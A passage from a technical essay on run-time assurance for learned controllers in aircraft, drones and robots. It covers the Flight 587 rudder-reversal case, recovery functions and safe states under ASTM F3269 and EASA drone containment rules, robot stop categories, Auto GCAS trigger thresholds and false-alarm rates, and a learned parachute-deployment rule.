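Coverage also depends on the variables the designer uses to describe it. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest speed, control authority, field of view or sensor range, and leave the choice open. A hazard that depends on an omitted variable will not appear as a gap in coverage. American Airlines Flight 587 is an example, although the bound there was a structural speed limit and not part of a run-time assurance system.

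An Airbus A300-600 took off from New York in November 2001 behind a Boeing 747 and flew through the 747's wake twice. During the second encounter, the first officer pressed the right rudder pedal fully and then reversed the input four times. The tail fin broke off about six and a half seconds after the first input. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

The aircraft was flying at about 251 knots when the fin separated, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004). The airline's manual gave 270 knots as the design manoeuvring speed. Many pilots believed that no control input could break the aircraft below that speed, and an FAA handbook encouraged this belief by describing the protection as covering any combination of control inputs. But engineers had designed the structure to survive only one abrupt, full input in one axis, starting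 from steady flight, and had assumed that the aircraft would then return to stable flight.

On Flight 587, each rudder reversal came while the aircraft was still swinging from the one before. The sideslip, the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, went from about 4° to 7° and then to between 11° and 12° in the other direction. The load on the fin reached about twice the limit load, which is the greatest load engineers expect in service. The design rules required the fin to withstand 1.5 times the limit load.

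The NTSB found that the fin had performed consistently with its design and certification. It determined that the probable cause was the loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs", and that the design of the rudder system and parts of the airline's training contributed. If the first officer had stopped at any point before the fin broke, the aircraft's natural stability would have returned the sideslip almost to zero. The aircraft stayed within its speed limit throughout, and the danger came from the order and timing of the commands.

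The regulators' first step, the FAA's *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010), requires flight manuals to warn that rapid, large, alternating control inputs may cause structural failure at any speed. Manufacturers had already added similar wording to the manuals of the main airliners in American service. But warnings and training were not enough. In 2008 an Air Canada flight went through four rudder reversals that took the load 29% over the limit, and an FAA survey found that many pilots did not know to avoid reversals even after specific training.

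The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) later changed the design rule. New designs of large aeroplane with powered rudders must now withstand a full pedal input followed by three full reversals, each made at the maximum sideslip angle. The older rule covered only a single full input. Airbus and Textron Aviation asked for one reversal instead of three, but the FAA refused because manufacturers' data showed that sideslip and the resulting load on the fin keep growing until about the third reversal, then level off. Airbus also asked to comply by using a monitor that warns the pilot. The FAA rejected this because a startled, busy pilot might not react correctly.

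The rule took effect in January 2023, more than 21 years after the accident. EASA had adopted a similar one in 2018. The FAA expects most manufacturers to comply through their control laws, so on many aircraft, software will keep a sequence of pedal inputs from overloading the fin.

A robot arm could fail in the same way while carrying a bucket or a hanging load. Each stroke might stay under the speed limit, but reversals in time with the load's swing would make the swing grow. Developers of learned controllers should test their bounds against the worst sequence of permitted commands as well as the worst single command. If they find a dangerous sequence, they can limit the angle of the swing or the rate of reversals. A limit on sideslip would have addressed the danger on Flight 587 more directly than a limit on speed.

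### Hazards that no motion limit expresses

Some robot hazards would not be caught by monitoring another motion variable. A kitchen robot may hand someone a pan slowly, gently and inside its permitted zone, and burn them because the handle is hot. A warehouse robot may open its gripper at a permitted position and drop a box on someone's foot. The coverage formula would reveal neither problem, because it counts the whole workspace as covered if the speed monitor and the stop function work everywhere the arm can reach.

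To turn a hazard into a bound, engineers need a quantity that assured sensors can measure and a limit that separates safe from unsafe values. They also need enough warning for the recovery function to act. Common robot hazards differ a great deal by this test:

| Hazard | Can engineers write a bound? |
|---|---|
| The arm hits someone too hard | Yes, on speed, force or distance from people |
| The arm leaves its work area | Yes, on position |
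| A carried load swings out of control | Yes, on swing angle or the rate of reversals |
| The gripper drops a load | Often, by linking release to a check that something supports the load |
| The robot hands over a hot object | Only with an assured temperature measurement |
| The robot hands over the wrong medicine | Not from motion or any simple physical measurement |

A dropped load is easier to guard against than it looks. A force sensor in the wrist can detect when a table has taken the weight, and an assured interlock can keep the gripper closed until then. The interlock needs no information about what the load is or why the robot is moving it. Preventing the load from slipping out of a closed gripper requires a separate bound on grip force.

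A temperature sensor would deal with the hot pan in much the same way, by blocking the handover of anything above a set temperature. But it would only address heat. The same robot could offer a knife blade first or pass someone a glass of cleaning fluid, and each of these hazards needs its own measurement. A developer of a general-purpose household robot is unlikely to list every such hazard.

Giving a patient the wrong medicine may be physically identical to giving the right one. A monitor that has to recognise tablets by sight and work out who should receive them could be as hard to assure as the learned controller. Changing the task can help, as it did in Sha's sorting example, where checking the answer was easier than producing it. If every package has a barcode, a simple assured component can compare the code with the patient's prescription. This makes one hazard checkable in one well-organised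 setting, provided the pharmacy has labelled the package correctly.

Where no such check exists, the developer can remove the hazard from the robot's job, for example by restricting the robot to a fixed list of cool, blunt and harmless objects. Otherwise the safety argument has to rest on evidence about the learned controller itself. The partial credit that Hook and colleagues proposed as a supplement would then be the only support for the safety argument on that hazard, and the safety assessment should record that the run-time assurance system does not protect against it.

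## Choosing a recovery function and a safe state

When a monitor detects a problem, the system needs something safe to switch to. Aircraft designers have always had to plan for this, because an aircraft with everything switched off will come down. Most robot arms bolted to a factory floor can safely stop, but stopping is much less safe for a robot that is balancing on two legs or holding something heavy over a person.

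### What F3269 requires

ASTM's main requirements for a recovery function are that it use only assured data from the input manager, that its output be available when the monitor selects it, and that it keep the system's output within the predefined bounds.

The rule on data excludes some attractive recovery functions. Suppose a household robot responds to trouble by putting its load down on the nearest clear surface. If a neural network finds that surface in camera images, the recovery depends on the same kind of function it is meant to protect against. Spring-loaded brakes need no data, which makes them much easier to assure.

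The choice also depends on whether the recovery function will be ready in time. A backup controller that has to start up first may take over too late, and a parachute is useless if the aircraft is too low for it to open. ASTM recommends, but does not require, that a recovery function report to the monitor when it cannot supply an output. Designers must still detect and handle the failure of any assured component.

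ASTM recommends that the recovery function return the system to normal operation where possible, but does not require it. A system that stays within its predefined bounds under the recovery function has also worked as intended. A landing, a stop or even a deliberate crash can therefore count as a recovery if those bounds allow it.

ASTM permits both fail-safe and fail-functional recoveries but doesn't define either closely. In ordinary engineering use, a fail-safe recovery, such as a parachute, gives up the task and puts the system in a harmless condition. A fail-functional recovery, such as a plain autopilot that flies on to the destination, keeps doing at least part of the task. The autopilot takes more evidence to assure because it needs more data and may have to work for hours instead of half a minute.

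If a system has several recovery functions, the monitor must have a priority scheme for choosing between them. ASTM counts a recovery function as available only if it is working and suits the situation, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome. The monitor must also be able to switch from one recovery function to another. For example, a delivery drone might try to fly to a landing site and, if that fails, release a parachute.

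The monitor can rank recovery options by risk only if it has assured information about the surroundings, because a parachute descent may be acceptable over a field but dangerous over a motorway. If it lacks that information, engineers have to fix the order in advance. It makes sense for each fallback to depend on fewer systems than the one before it, so that the last still works after the power, sensors and computers have failed.

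### Autopilots, pilots and parachutes

A conventional autopilot is the least disruptive recovery function for an aircraft that has one, because much of the evidence for it already exists. In ASTM's ground-collision example, an autopilot flies the recovery.

The standard's machine-learning example, described by Nagarajan and colleagues, is an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. A recovery function backs it up, and the pilot is a second fallback who can disengage the autopilot or take hold of the yoke.

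ASTM also allows a person to act as a recovery function. This fits poorly with its ground-collision example, which treats the pilot as unassured. The machine-learning example is easier to defend because an assured recovery function acts before the pilot has to. If the pilot were the only fallback, the design would rely on a surprised person to react correctly, which the FAA refused to do in its rudder rule.

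Flight-test teams rely on a person in this way. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft whose neural network learned how the aircraft differed from its designers' model. A safety pilot served as a "catch-all" recovery function, ready to take over after any misbehaviour. Robot laboratories do something similar when someone stands by with an emergency stop button. This arrangement works well for testing, but it is a poor fit for a product meant to work without a person watching it.

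Drones have more drastic options, since nobody is on board. ARPAS-UK's *Probability of a UAS flyaway* (2025) notes that a flight termination system without a parachute causes a direct crash, while one with a parachute may put the drone in the water or on a road if it malfunctions.

A parachute softens the impact but makes the landing point harder to predict. If a drone's motors stop while it is flying at 30 metres per second at a height of 120 metres, it falls for about 4.9 seconds and lands about 150 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. With a parachute that lowers it at 5 metres per second, it takes 24 seconds to come down, and a wind of 10 metres per second carries it 240 metres. A direct crash may be the better choice over empty land with a village nearby, while a parachute may be better where people could be directly below.

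### ALAADy, a cargo drone that may crash

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) relied heavily on the argument for termination in the cargo drone project mentioned earlier, Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery (ALAADy). In *Geofencing requirements for onboard safe operation monitoring*, Torens, Nikodem and colleagues (2020) describe several possible aircraft, each carrying about a tonne over some 600 kilometres of sparsely populated land. They would fly low to avoid most other air traffic.

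DLR's *Design and simulation of a system with one ton payload* explains why the team chose termination. Unmanned aircraft were not reliable enough to certify to the standards for crewed aviation, and full certification would have made these designs uneconomic. The team therefore restricted where the aircraft could fly instead of making it more reliable, and proposed automatic monitoring to enforce the restrictions.

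The monitor that triggers termination at the geofence works independently of the rest of the system. Torens and colleagues propose writing its rules in a formal logic that can refer to past and present values. Engineers can then generate a monitor that provably matches its specification.

DLR's *Realisation of a prototype* suggests that, under this scheme, a crash may become an economic risk that engineers can consider separately from the safety of the operation. The safe state is then a crashed aircraft in an empty field, which is a reasonable definition if the field is empty. But sparsely populated land still has some people on it, so termination reduces the chance of hitting someone but does not protect a person underneath.

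DLR ran a concept and simulation study from 2016 to 2019 and followed it with a smaller demonstrator. DLR's *Overland flight with the unmanned ALAADy demonstrator* describes an unmanned gyrocopter intended to carry up to 150 kilograms across country. Choosing this airframe made recovery easier before anyone wrote any software. A gyrocopter's rotor turns without engine power in flight and keeps turning as the aircraft descends, so the aircraft can come down fairly gently after its engine stops.

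### Europe's containment rules for drones

European regulators now set numerical values for this kind of protection. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) gives accepted ways to comply with the rules for the "specific" category of drone operations, between low-risk flying that needs no authorisation and flying that needs a certified aircraft. The operator defines an operational volume where the drone should stay and a surrounding ground risk buffer where it may come down. EASA added the new text to its consolidated rules, *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, in June 2026.

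There are three levels of containment:

| Subject | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | No probable single failure could cause it, or the probability is below 1 in 1,000 per flight hour | Same as low | No remote single failure could cause it, or the probability is below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour |
| Response to leaving | Start to end the flight immediately | Same | Same |
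| Width of the buffer | In principle, at least the maximum height of the operational volume | Also allows for failures, weather, delays and how the drone comes down | Same as medium |
| Leaving the buffer | No requirement | No single failure could cause it, and relevant software and electronics follow a recognised standard | Same as medium |
| Proof | The applicant's declaration, backed by a design appraisal and tests | Supporting evidence, including flight tests or validated simulation | EASA verifies the design |

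Engineers expect a "probable" failure at least once in the life of a single drone. A "remote" failure is unlikely in any one drone but may happen several times across all drones of that type. EASA accepts three example methods of keeping a drone inside the buffer: an independent flight termination system, an independent emergency control system that ends the flight in a controlled way, or a tether. The UK CAA's *COR* has the same numerical limits and adds a fourth method, a fail-safe health monitor that reacts when a critical feature such as navigation fails.

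The required containment level depends partly on how many people live nearby. The operator calculates the average population density beyond the buffer, out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 kilometres and at most 35. If an operation has one of the two lowest ratings for confidence that the drone will stay under control, a drone between 8 and 20 metres across needs medium containment where the surrounding land averages fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. It needs high containment where the average is at least 50 but below 500. At 500 or more, the operation does not qualify for the specific category.

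The earlier version of the rules that Torens and colleagues quoted in 2020 had a single enhanced level, which combined the 1-in-10,000 limit with the ban on single failures that could take the drone out of the buffer. The new medium level keeps that ban but allows the drone to leave its operational volume ten times as often. EASA describes the new version as relaxing some containment requirements. In effect, the medium level loosens the requirements on the drone's ordinary controller but keeps strict ones on the system that ends the flight.

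That division suits a learned controller. Elsewhere in the same document, EASA sets test hours with a statistical rule. Under this rule, 3,000 hours without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 per hour, with 95% confidence. A small fleet could fly that many hours in a few months. The flights would have to represent real use, but ordinary testing can demonstrate this rate, unlike the one in a billion required in commercial aviation.

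Standards for the termination equipment are less settled. CEN's *Means to terminate flight, requirements, and verification* (2026), a draft European standard with technical specifications, test methods and pass criteria, went to a formal vote in April.

### What it means for a robot to stop

A robot's equivalent of flight termination is the stop. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories:

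- **Category 0** removes power from the motors at once. The robot comes to rest under its brakes and its own friction, possibly away from its planned path.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the motors bring the robot to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- **Category 2** brings the robot to a controlled stop and leaves the power on, so that the motors can hold it in position.

A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment. Many industrial arms have brakes that are held open by electricity, so springs close them when power is lost. A category 1 stop is gentler and more predictable, but it relies on motors and drives that may be part of the fault. A category 2 stop needs an assured check that the robot is staying still, because the arm remains powered and could start moving again.

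These categories fall naturally into an order of priority. An arm might make a category 2 stop for a minor problem, remove power if it then fails to hold still, and make a category 0 stop if the controlled stop fails.

For a bolted arm with a light, harmless load, stopping is about as simple as a recovery function gets, because the arm cannot fall over or drift away. But stopping the arm leaves the rest of the system running. A kitchen robot that freezes while holding a pan of oil over a flame has not reached a safe state, and its recovery function should also turn off the hob.

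### Loads, trapped people and blocked exits

Brakes on an arm's joints do not keep its gripper closed. A vacuum gripper may release its load soon after the pump stops, and a motor-driven one may loosen when it loses power. Designers can avoid this with a gripper held closed by a spring or a self-locking screw. They must still show that it can hold the heaviest and most slippery permitted load through an emergency stop, when the deceleration may pull hard on the grip.

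The same gripper is dangerous if it has closed on someone's hand. An arm can also pin a person against a table or wall, and applying its brakes may then keep the force on them. When a person is trapped, reaching a safe state usually requires movement. The robot might open its gripper, back off a few centimetres the way it came, or let someone release the brakes and push it away.

The right action depends on what the robot is holding. Opening the gripper frees a trapped hand, but would drop a box if the robot were holding one. Releasing the brakes frees a person under the arm but may let the arm sag onto someone else. An assured force sensor can sometimes tell these cases apart, because a hanging load pulls the wrist down, while a hand trapped between the arm and a table pushes it up. Recognising a person pinned sideways while the arm is also carrying a load would be harder.

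Software is unlikely to resolve every such case, and it is often simplest to prevent the conflict. Designers can leave enough space around the arm that it cannot pin anyone, or limit its force so that a person can push free.

A wheeled robot with a wide, stable base can stop almost anywhere without falling, but it can still create a hazard by stopping in the wrong place. A hospital delivery robot that halts in a doorway during a fire avoids hitting people but blocks their way out. Driving to a parking place first would be a fail-functional recovery, which would need assured navigation and obstacle detection. It is simpler to keep the robot out of narrow escape routes, or to make it light enough to push aside once its brakes are off. DLR made the same choice when it restricted the drone's route so that a crude recovery would be good enough.

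### Robots that fall over

Walking robots lack the main advantage that other robots have over aircraft, which is the ability to stop safely by cutting power. ISO's draft standard *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include two-legged and four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. A category 0 stop may cause an accident with these machines because it immediately removes the power they need to balance.

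A simple model shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a weight on top of a stiff, massless rod that pivots at the ground. If it starts at rest with a small tilt θ₀, the tilt after time t is roughly

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g)

Here h is the height of the weight and g is the acceleration due to gravity. When h is 0.9 metres, τ is about 0.3 seconds, and a tilt of 3° grows to 30° in about 0.9 seconds. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram object falling nearly ten metres.

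The obvious alternative is to have the robot crouch or sit before cutting power, which amounts to a category 1 stop for a walking robot. This works only if the robot can still balance when the monitor acts and has working motors, working joint sensors and a good estimate of its tilt. The recovery function is then a balance controller. Engineers may be able to assure a simple one for slow walking on flat ground, but they would have to stop the learned controller from running, jumping or climbing wherever the simple one could not recover. That restriction would remove much of the reason for using a learned controller.

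A learned policy might make a robot fall more gently than a hand-written one would, by bending the robot's knees or turning it away from a person. It would still be an unassured function, so under F3269 it could not serve as the recovery function. A developer could use it to reduce damage to the robot, as long as the safety argument did not depend on it.

ISO started the draft standard because its existing standards left a gap. According to ISO's proposal, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these machines, those for industrial robots do not address the risks of mobility, and the one for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites. The draft is still at an early stage. It was at the working-draft stage in ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (2025) and had reached a committee draft by mid-2026. DIN (2026), the German standards institute,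 lists a project begun in January to adopt it in Europe.

The ISO project is also limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves homes and hospitals to other standards. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into particular applications. A developer who wants to put a humanoid in a home will get limited help from the project even after ISO publishes it.

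### Which recoveries are simple enough to assure

The practical test is whether the last fallback leaves people safe without help from the learned controller, and preferably without power:

| Robot | Last fallback | Simple enough to assure? |
|---|---|---|
| Bolted arm with a light, harmless load | Apply the brakes | Yes |
| Bolted arm with a heavy load | Apply the brakes and keep the gripper closed | Usually, after tests with the permitted loads |
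| Arm that can trap a person | Stop, then release or back off | Only if the design prevents conflicts with held loads |
| Wheeled robot with a stable base | Apply the brakes | Yes, away from escape routes and steep slopes |
| Walking robot with nobody in reach | Remove power and let it fall | Yes, if assured barriers or sensors keep people away |
| Walking robot beside people | Balance, then crouch | Only for slow, limited movement, and not after a loss of power |

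Letting a walking robot fall in an empty area follows the logic of ALAADy. The simplest buffer in the drone rules is as wide as the drone's maximum flight height. A toppling robot reaches about its own height, plus some allowance for its speed and anything it carries. If a fence keeps people outside that distance, a fall mainly costs the owner money. Without the fence, the developer has to assure a balance controller and also explain what protects people nearby when the battery fails.

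## Setting the threshold at which the monitor intervenes

A recovery takes time, and the aircraft or robot keeps moving until the recovery takes effect. The monitor therefore has to intervene while the system is still safe, early enough for the recovery to succeed. But if it intervenes too early, it interrupts a controller that was working correctly.

### Why the threshold lies inside the bounds

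Crossing the predefined bounds is already a failure of the run-time assurance system, so designers derive a tighter limit from them, the trigger threshold. Inside the threshold is the nominal region, where the unassured function may stay in control. Between the threshold and the bounds is the recovery region, where a recovery function has control. ASTM describes four scenarios, all of which start in the nominal region:

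| Scenario | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | The system stays within the threshold | The unassured function keeps control |
| b | The system crosses the threshold and comes back | The unassured function regains control |
| c | The system crosses the threshold and cannot get back, or the unassured function keeps demanding too much | The recovery function keeps control, and the system stays safely in the recovery region |
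| d | The system crosses the threshold and then the predefined bounds | The run-time assurance system has failed |

Scenario d can happen even when the monitor, switch and recovery function all work as designed, because the recovery region may be too narrow for the manoeuvre.

To find out how wide it has to be, designers must count every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM's requirements cover the time needed to:

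- sense the problem and pass on the data
- determine that the system has crossed the threshold
- select a recovery function
- initialise it
- switch to it
- carry out the recovery
- return inside the threshold, where that is possible

Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 m/s in a 30° dive, so that it loses 100 metres of height every second. If everything before the recovery takes one second, the aircraft drops 100 metres in that time. The recovery function then pulls up with a net acceleration a of 40 m/s² at right angles to the flight path, which is roughly what gravity leaves of a 5 g pull. The path curves upwards in an arc of radius v²/a, or 1,000 metres, where v is the speed. Before it is level, the aircraft loses another

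(v²/a)(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 134 m

The total is about 235 metres, and each further half second of delay adds 50 metres. A real aircraft would need more, because this calculation assumes the wings are already level and the full pull begins instantly.

The calculation also assumes that the dive gets no steeper during the one-second delay, although the unassured function is still in control then. If it steepens the dive by 5°, the total rises to about 290 metres. Designers who have little evidence about a learned controller should assume that it will send the worst command it can until the switch acts.

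The right threshold height depends on how steep the dive is. In a 60° dive, the same aircraft would need about 670 metres. A monitor that always intervened at that height would interrupt the pilot in the 30° dive more than four seconds too early. ASTM therefore allows the threshold to change with conditions. The monitor then has to recompute it continually, and ASTM notes that the result may be so imprecise that it needs an extra safety margin.

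### Finding the states from which recovery still works

A system can be within its bounds but no longer able to avoid leaving them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The safe region has to exclude states like this one.

Engineers look for a region that is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it stays inside while a given controller is running. For a controller that brakes a car at b metres per second squared, one such region contains every state in which the distance to a wall ahead is at least v²/(2b), where v is the car's speed. At 100 miles per hour and a braking rate of 8 m/s², that distance is about 125 metres. The region depends on the controller and the conditions, so it shrinks if the road is icy.

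Run-time assurance relies on the recovery function for safety. If the monitor always intervenes before the system leaves the region that is forward invariant under that function, a working recovery is available whatever the unassured function does.

Engineers can compute the region beforehand, as in the car example. The monitor then only has to check whether the current state lies inside it, which is fast, and assessors can examine the region before anyone uses the system. But the computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. A robot arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so a table with just ten values for each would have 100 trillion entries. Some methods avoid a full table, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the regions they produce may be much smaller than the true safe region. A monitor that uses such a small region will intervene unnecessarily.

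The alternative is to simulate the recovery manoeuvre continually from the current state, and to intervene before it would no longer work. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this as a single number:

h_I(x) = min { h(φ_b(θ, x)) for every θ from 0 to T, and h_b(φ_b(T, x)) }

The symbols mean:

- x is the system's current state, such as its position, speed and attitude.
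- φ_b(θ, x) is the predicted state after θ seconds of the recovery manoeuvre, starting from x.
- T is the length of the simulated manoeuvre in seconds.
- h is the margin to the bounds, which is negative if the system is outside them.
- h_b is the margin inside a smaller region that engineers already know to be safe under the recovery function, such as steady level flight.
- min takes the smallest of these margins, so h_I(x) is the worst margin during the manoeuvre or at its end.

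If h_I(x) is zero or more, a recovery that starts now will work, provided the prediction is right. The monitor should intervene while h_I(x) is still slightly positive, to allow for delays and errors. The condition on the final state is essential because, without it, a recovery could count as successful even if the aircraft had cleared one ridge and was heading for the next when the simulation ended.

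This method is a safety filter that blends the pilot's commands with the recovery manoeuvre instead of switching between them. Singletary and colleagues tested it on VISTA, a modified F-16, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. A pilot on board tried to break limits on g-load, altitude and position, and the system enforced the limits every time. These tests are good evidence that the method can run fast enough for a fighter jet, but fourteen scenarios are far too few to reveal rare failures.

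A simulation is easier to update than a precomputed region, because engineers can change the model's inputs when the terrain or payload changes instead of recomputing the whole region. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that predictions may become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. A simulation also checks only some points along the path. At 200 m/s, checks every tenth of a second are 20 metres apart, so the predicted path could pass through a narrow obstacle between two of them. Closer checks or an extra margin can deal with this. The simulation is also part of the monitor, so developers have to assure its model of the aircraft as well as its code.

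### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16 system that saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016 intervenes when it predicts a collision, rather than at a fixed height. It bases the prediction on the aircraft's navigation data, its performance and a digital terrain map. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system acts at the last instant, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

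The US Air Force had tried warnings first. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that after a decade of work on the problem, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground was still the service's leading cause of aircraft losses. It identified excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. A warning also cannot help an unconscious pilot. Crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground account for 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

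The designers of the automatic system therefore followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch off a system that impedes them, and it protects nobody when it is off. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft.

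The flight-test team had pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. From these flights, the team worked out the latest point at which a pilot would still regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance. The nuisance budget is the time between that point and the last moment at which a maximum-performance recovery would clear the ground, and the threshold has to fall within it. Earlier projects had measured nuisance by height above the ground, and Lyons and colleagues considered the use of time new.

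Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in the system depended mainly on how well it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it matched what they had learned to do. The group was small and knew the system unusually well, but the pilots' priorities fit the earlier experience with warnings.

A strong recovery lets the monitor wait until the aircraft is closer to the ground. If the aircraft in the worked example could pull only half as hard, it would need about 370 metres to recover instead of 235, and the monitor would have to intervene more than a second earlier. Large aircraft have this problem because they cannot manoeuvre like fighters. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* describes an algorithm for them that predicts three or five escape paths at once. It waits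 until every path leads to a predicted collision, allowing for a safety margin, then takes the one with the longest time to impact. A robot's monitor could likewise check whether the robot can stop, back away or swerve, and intervene only when the last workable option is about to disappear. Engineers would have to assure each of these manoeuvres.

Lockheed Martin reports that more than 600 F-16s carry Auto GCAS. The Air Force began fielding it on the F-35 in 2019. The US Navy will start installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave that figure in December 2026 when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят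 американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

The true number may be higher, since Lockheed Martin gives the same total on a web page that still describes the 2019 F-35 fielding as a future event. The count is strong evidence that the threshold makes the system intervene late enough for pilots to leave it on and early enough to save some of them. It does not show how often the system activates falsely or fails to prevent a crash.

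### How many false activations are acceptable

ASTM recommends that designers choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate and record that rate in the specification of the larger system. It doesn't specify what rate is acceptable. This is reasonable for a standard that covers everything from small drones to parts of crewed aircraft, but it leaves each developer with a difficult choice.

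Even a small error rate can be intolerable when a monitor checks many times a second. Suppose a monitor wrongly detects danger once in 10,000 checks, with each error independent of the others. At ten checks a second, it would stop the robot needlessly about every 17 minutes, or about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. Operators would soon look for a way to disable the monitor.

One remedy is for the monitor to intervene only after two bad checks in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is one in 100 million, and the monitor would intervene needlessly about once in 116 days of continuous operation. The diving aircraft would lose only 10 metres during the extra tenth of a second. However, sensor errors are often not independent. Glare on a camera can last for several seconds, so the second check would probably be wrong too. Developers should measure how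 long false readings last before they rely on this remedy.

Civil aviation offers some numbers for comparison. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, proposed a way to certify ground collision avoidance for light aircraft. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. They separate two kinds of false activation:

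- A nuisance activation happens when a system that is working as designed intervenes too early. They propose a goal of one in 1,000 flight hours for cruising flight at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. They would allow up to one in ten hours for continuous flight closer to the terrain.
- An erroneous activation results from a fault, such as a mistake in the terrain map. If it could itself lead to a collision, they propose a limit of one in 10,000 flight hours near airports and one in 100,000 en route.

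The monitor that errs every 17 minutes would err 3,600 times as often as the cruise goal allows. To meet the goal at ten checks a second, it could make only one independent error in 36 million checks.

Such a rate is also hard to demonstrate. LeClair and colleagues based their proposal on 53 flights totalling 61 hours, in which an experimental system caused few nuisances. Under the statistical rule in EASA's drone guidance, a developer would need about 3,000 hours without a nuisance to support a rate below one per 1,000 hours. LeClair and colleagues think flight tests and simulator sessions alone are unlikely to be enough, and recommend large numbers of randomised computer simulations.

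A risk ratio measures the overall benefit of a collision avoidance system. It is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. For example, if 100 aircraft would crash without the system, and with it 20 still crash and 5 others crash because of it, the ratio is 0.25. A system can therefore be worth having even if it sometimes fails or causes harm.

This argument works for a safety system added to an aircraft that regulators already allow people to fly. It is much weaker for a learned controller that is allowed to operate only because the monitor is there. Using such a robot should be compared with not using it at all, or with the machine or person it replaces. The F-16's ranking of rules needs to change for the same reason. Not impeding the pilot can rank above avoiding collision because a trained pilot is usually right. For an uncertified controller, avoiding harm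 to people should come first, and a robot that stops too often should stay out of service until its developers improve it.

### Learning when to open a parachute

A fixed threshold intervenes too early in some conditions and too late in others, so developers may want to learn a better one from data. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) did this for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box around its planned route. The recovery function turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, so the decision to intervene was irreversible. Without intervention, random winds pushed the drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights.

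The switching rule was trained by trial and error in the simulator. Leaving the box carried a penalty of 1, and opening the parachute a smaller penalty, α. At the last moment when the parachute could still keep the drone inside, opening it is worthwhile if the chance of leaving otherwise exceeds α. α is therefore the highest risk of leaving the box at which the drone should continue its mission. In a real product, this value should come from the safety assessment, not from whoever tunes the training.

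The first attempts failed because the rule opened the parachute on every flight. Training includes random actions, and over the hundreds or thousands of steps in a flight, one of them was almost certain to open the parachute. The drone hardly ever completed a mission, so training produced little evidence that continuing a flight could be worthwhile. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting from flights controlled by a simple rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge of the box. After further training, the learned rule consistently balanced staying inside the box against avoiding needless deployments better than the fixed-distance rule did.

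This result is encouraging but modest. It comes from simulating a single simple mission. The parachute model added drag only in the vertical direction, so it may not accurately show how far the wind would carry a real drone. A fixed distance is also an easy rule to improve on, because it does not account for speed or wind. A more demanding comparison would be with a monitor that simulates the parachute descent and opens the parachute before the predicted landing point leaves the box.

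A learned switching rule would also need to be assured. If developers add a monitor because they cannot verify the neural network in the controller, putting another neural network in the monitor leaves them with the same verification problem.

Lazarus and colleagues avoided neural networks for this reason. Their simulator had more than 250 variables, but their rule used only nine: three distances to the edge of the box, three components of the drone's velocity, two of the wind's, and whether the parachute was already open. Each variable has one weight for continuing the flight and one for deploying the parachute, and the rule chooses the action with the higher weighted total. An engineer can fix those 18 weights and calculate exactly where the drone would deploy its parachute at any velocity and wind.

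That makes the rule easy to check, but someone still has to show that the parachute works from every state in which the rule waits. A safer arrangement would keep a conventional assured threshold as the final limit and let the learned rule intervene only before that limit is reached. A mistake by the learned rule could then cause a needless recovery but could not delay a necessary one. This works well if the recovery is a gentle stop, but less well if it is a parachute, because each needless deployment brings a drone down somewhere nobody chose.

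### Predicting an arm, its load and the people around it

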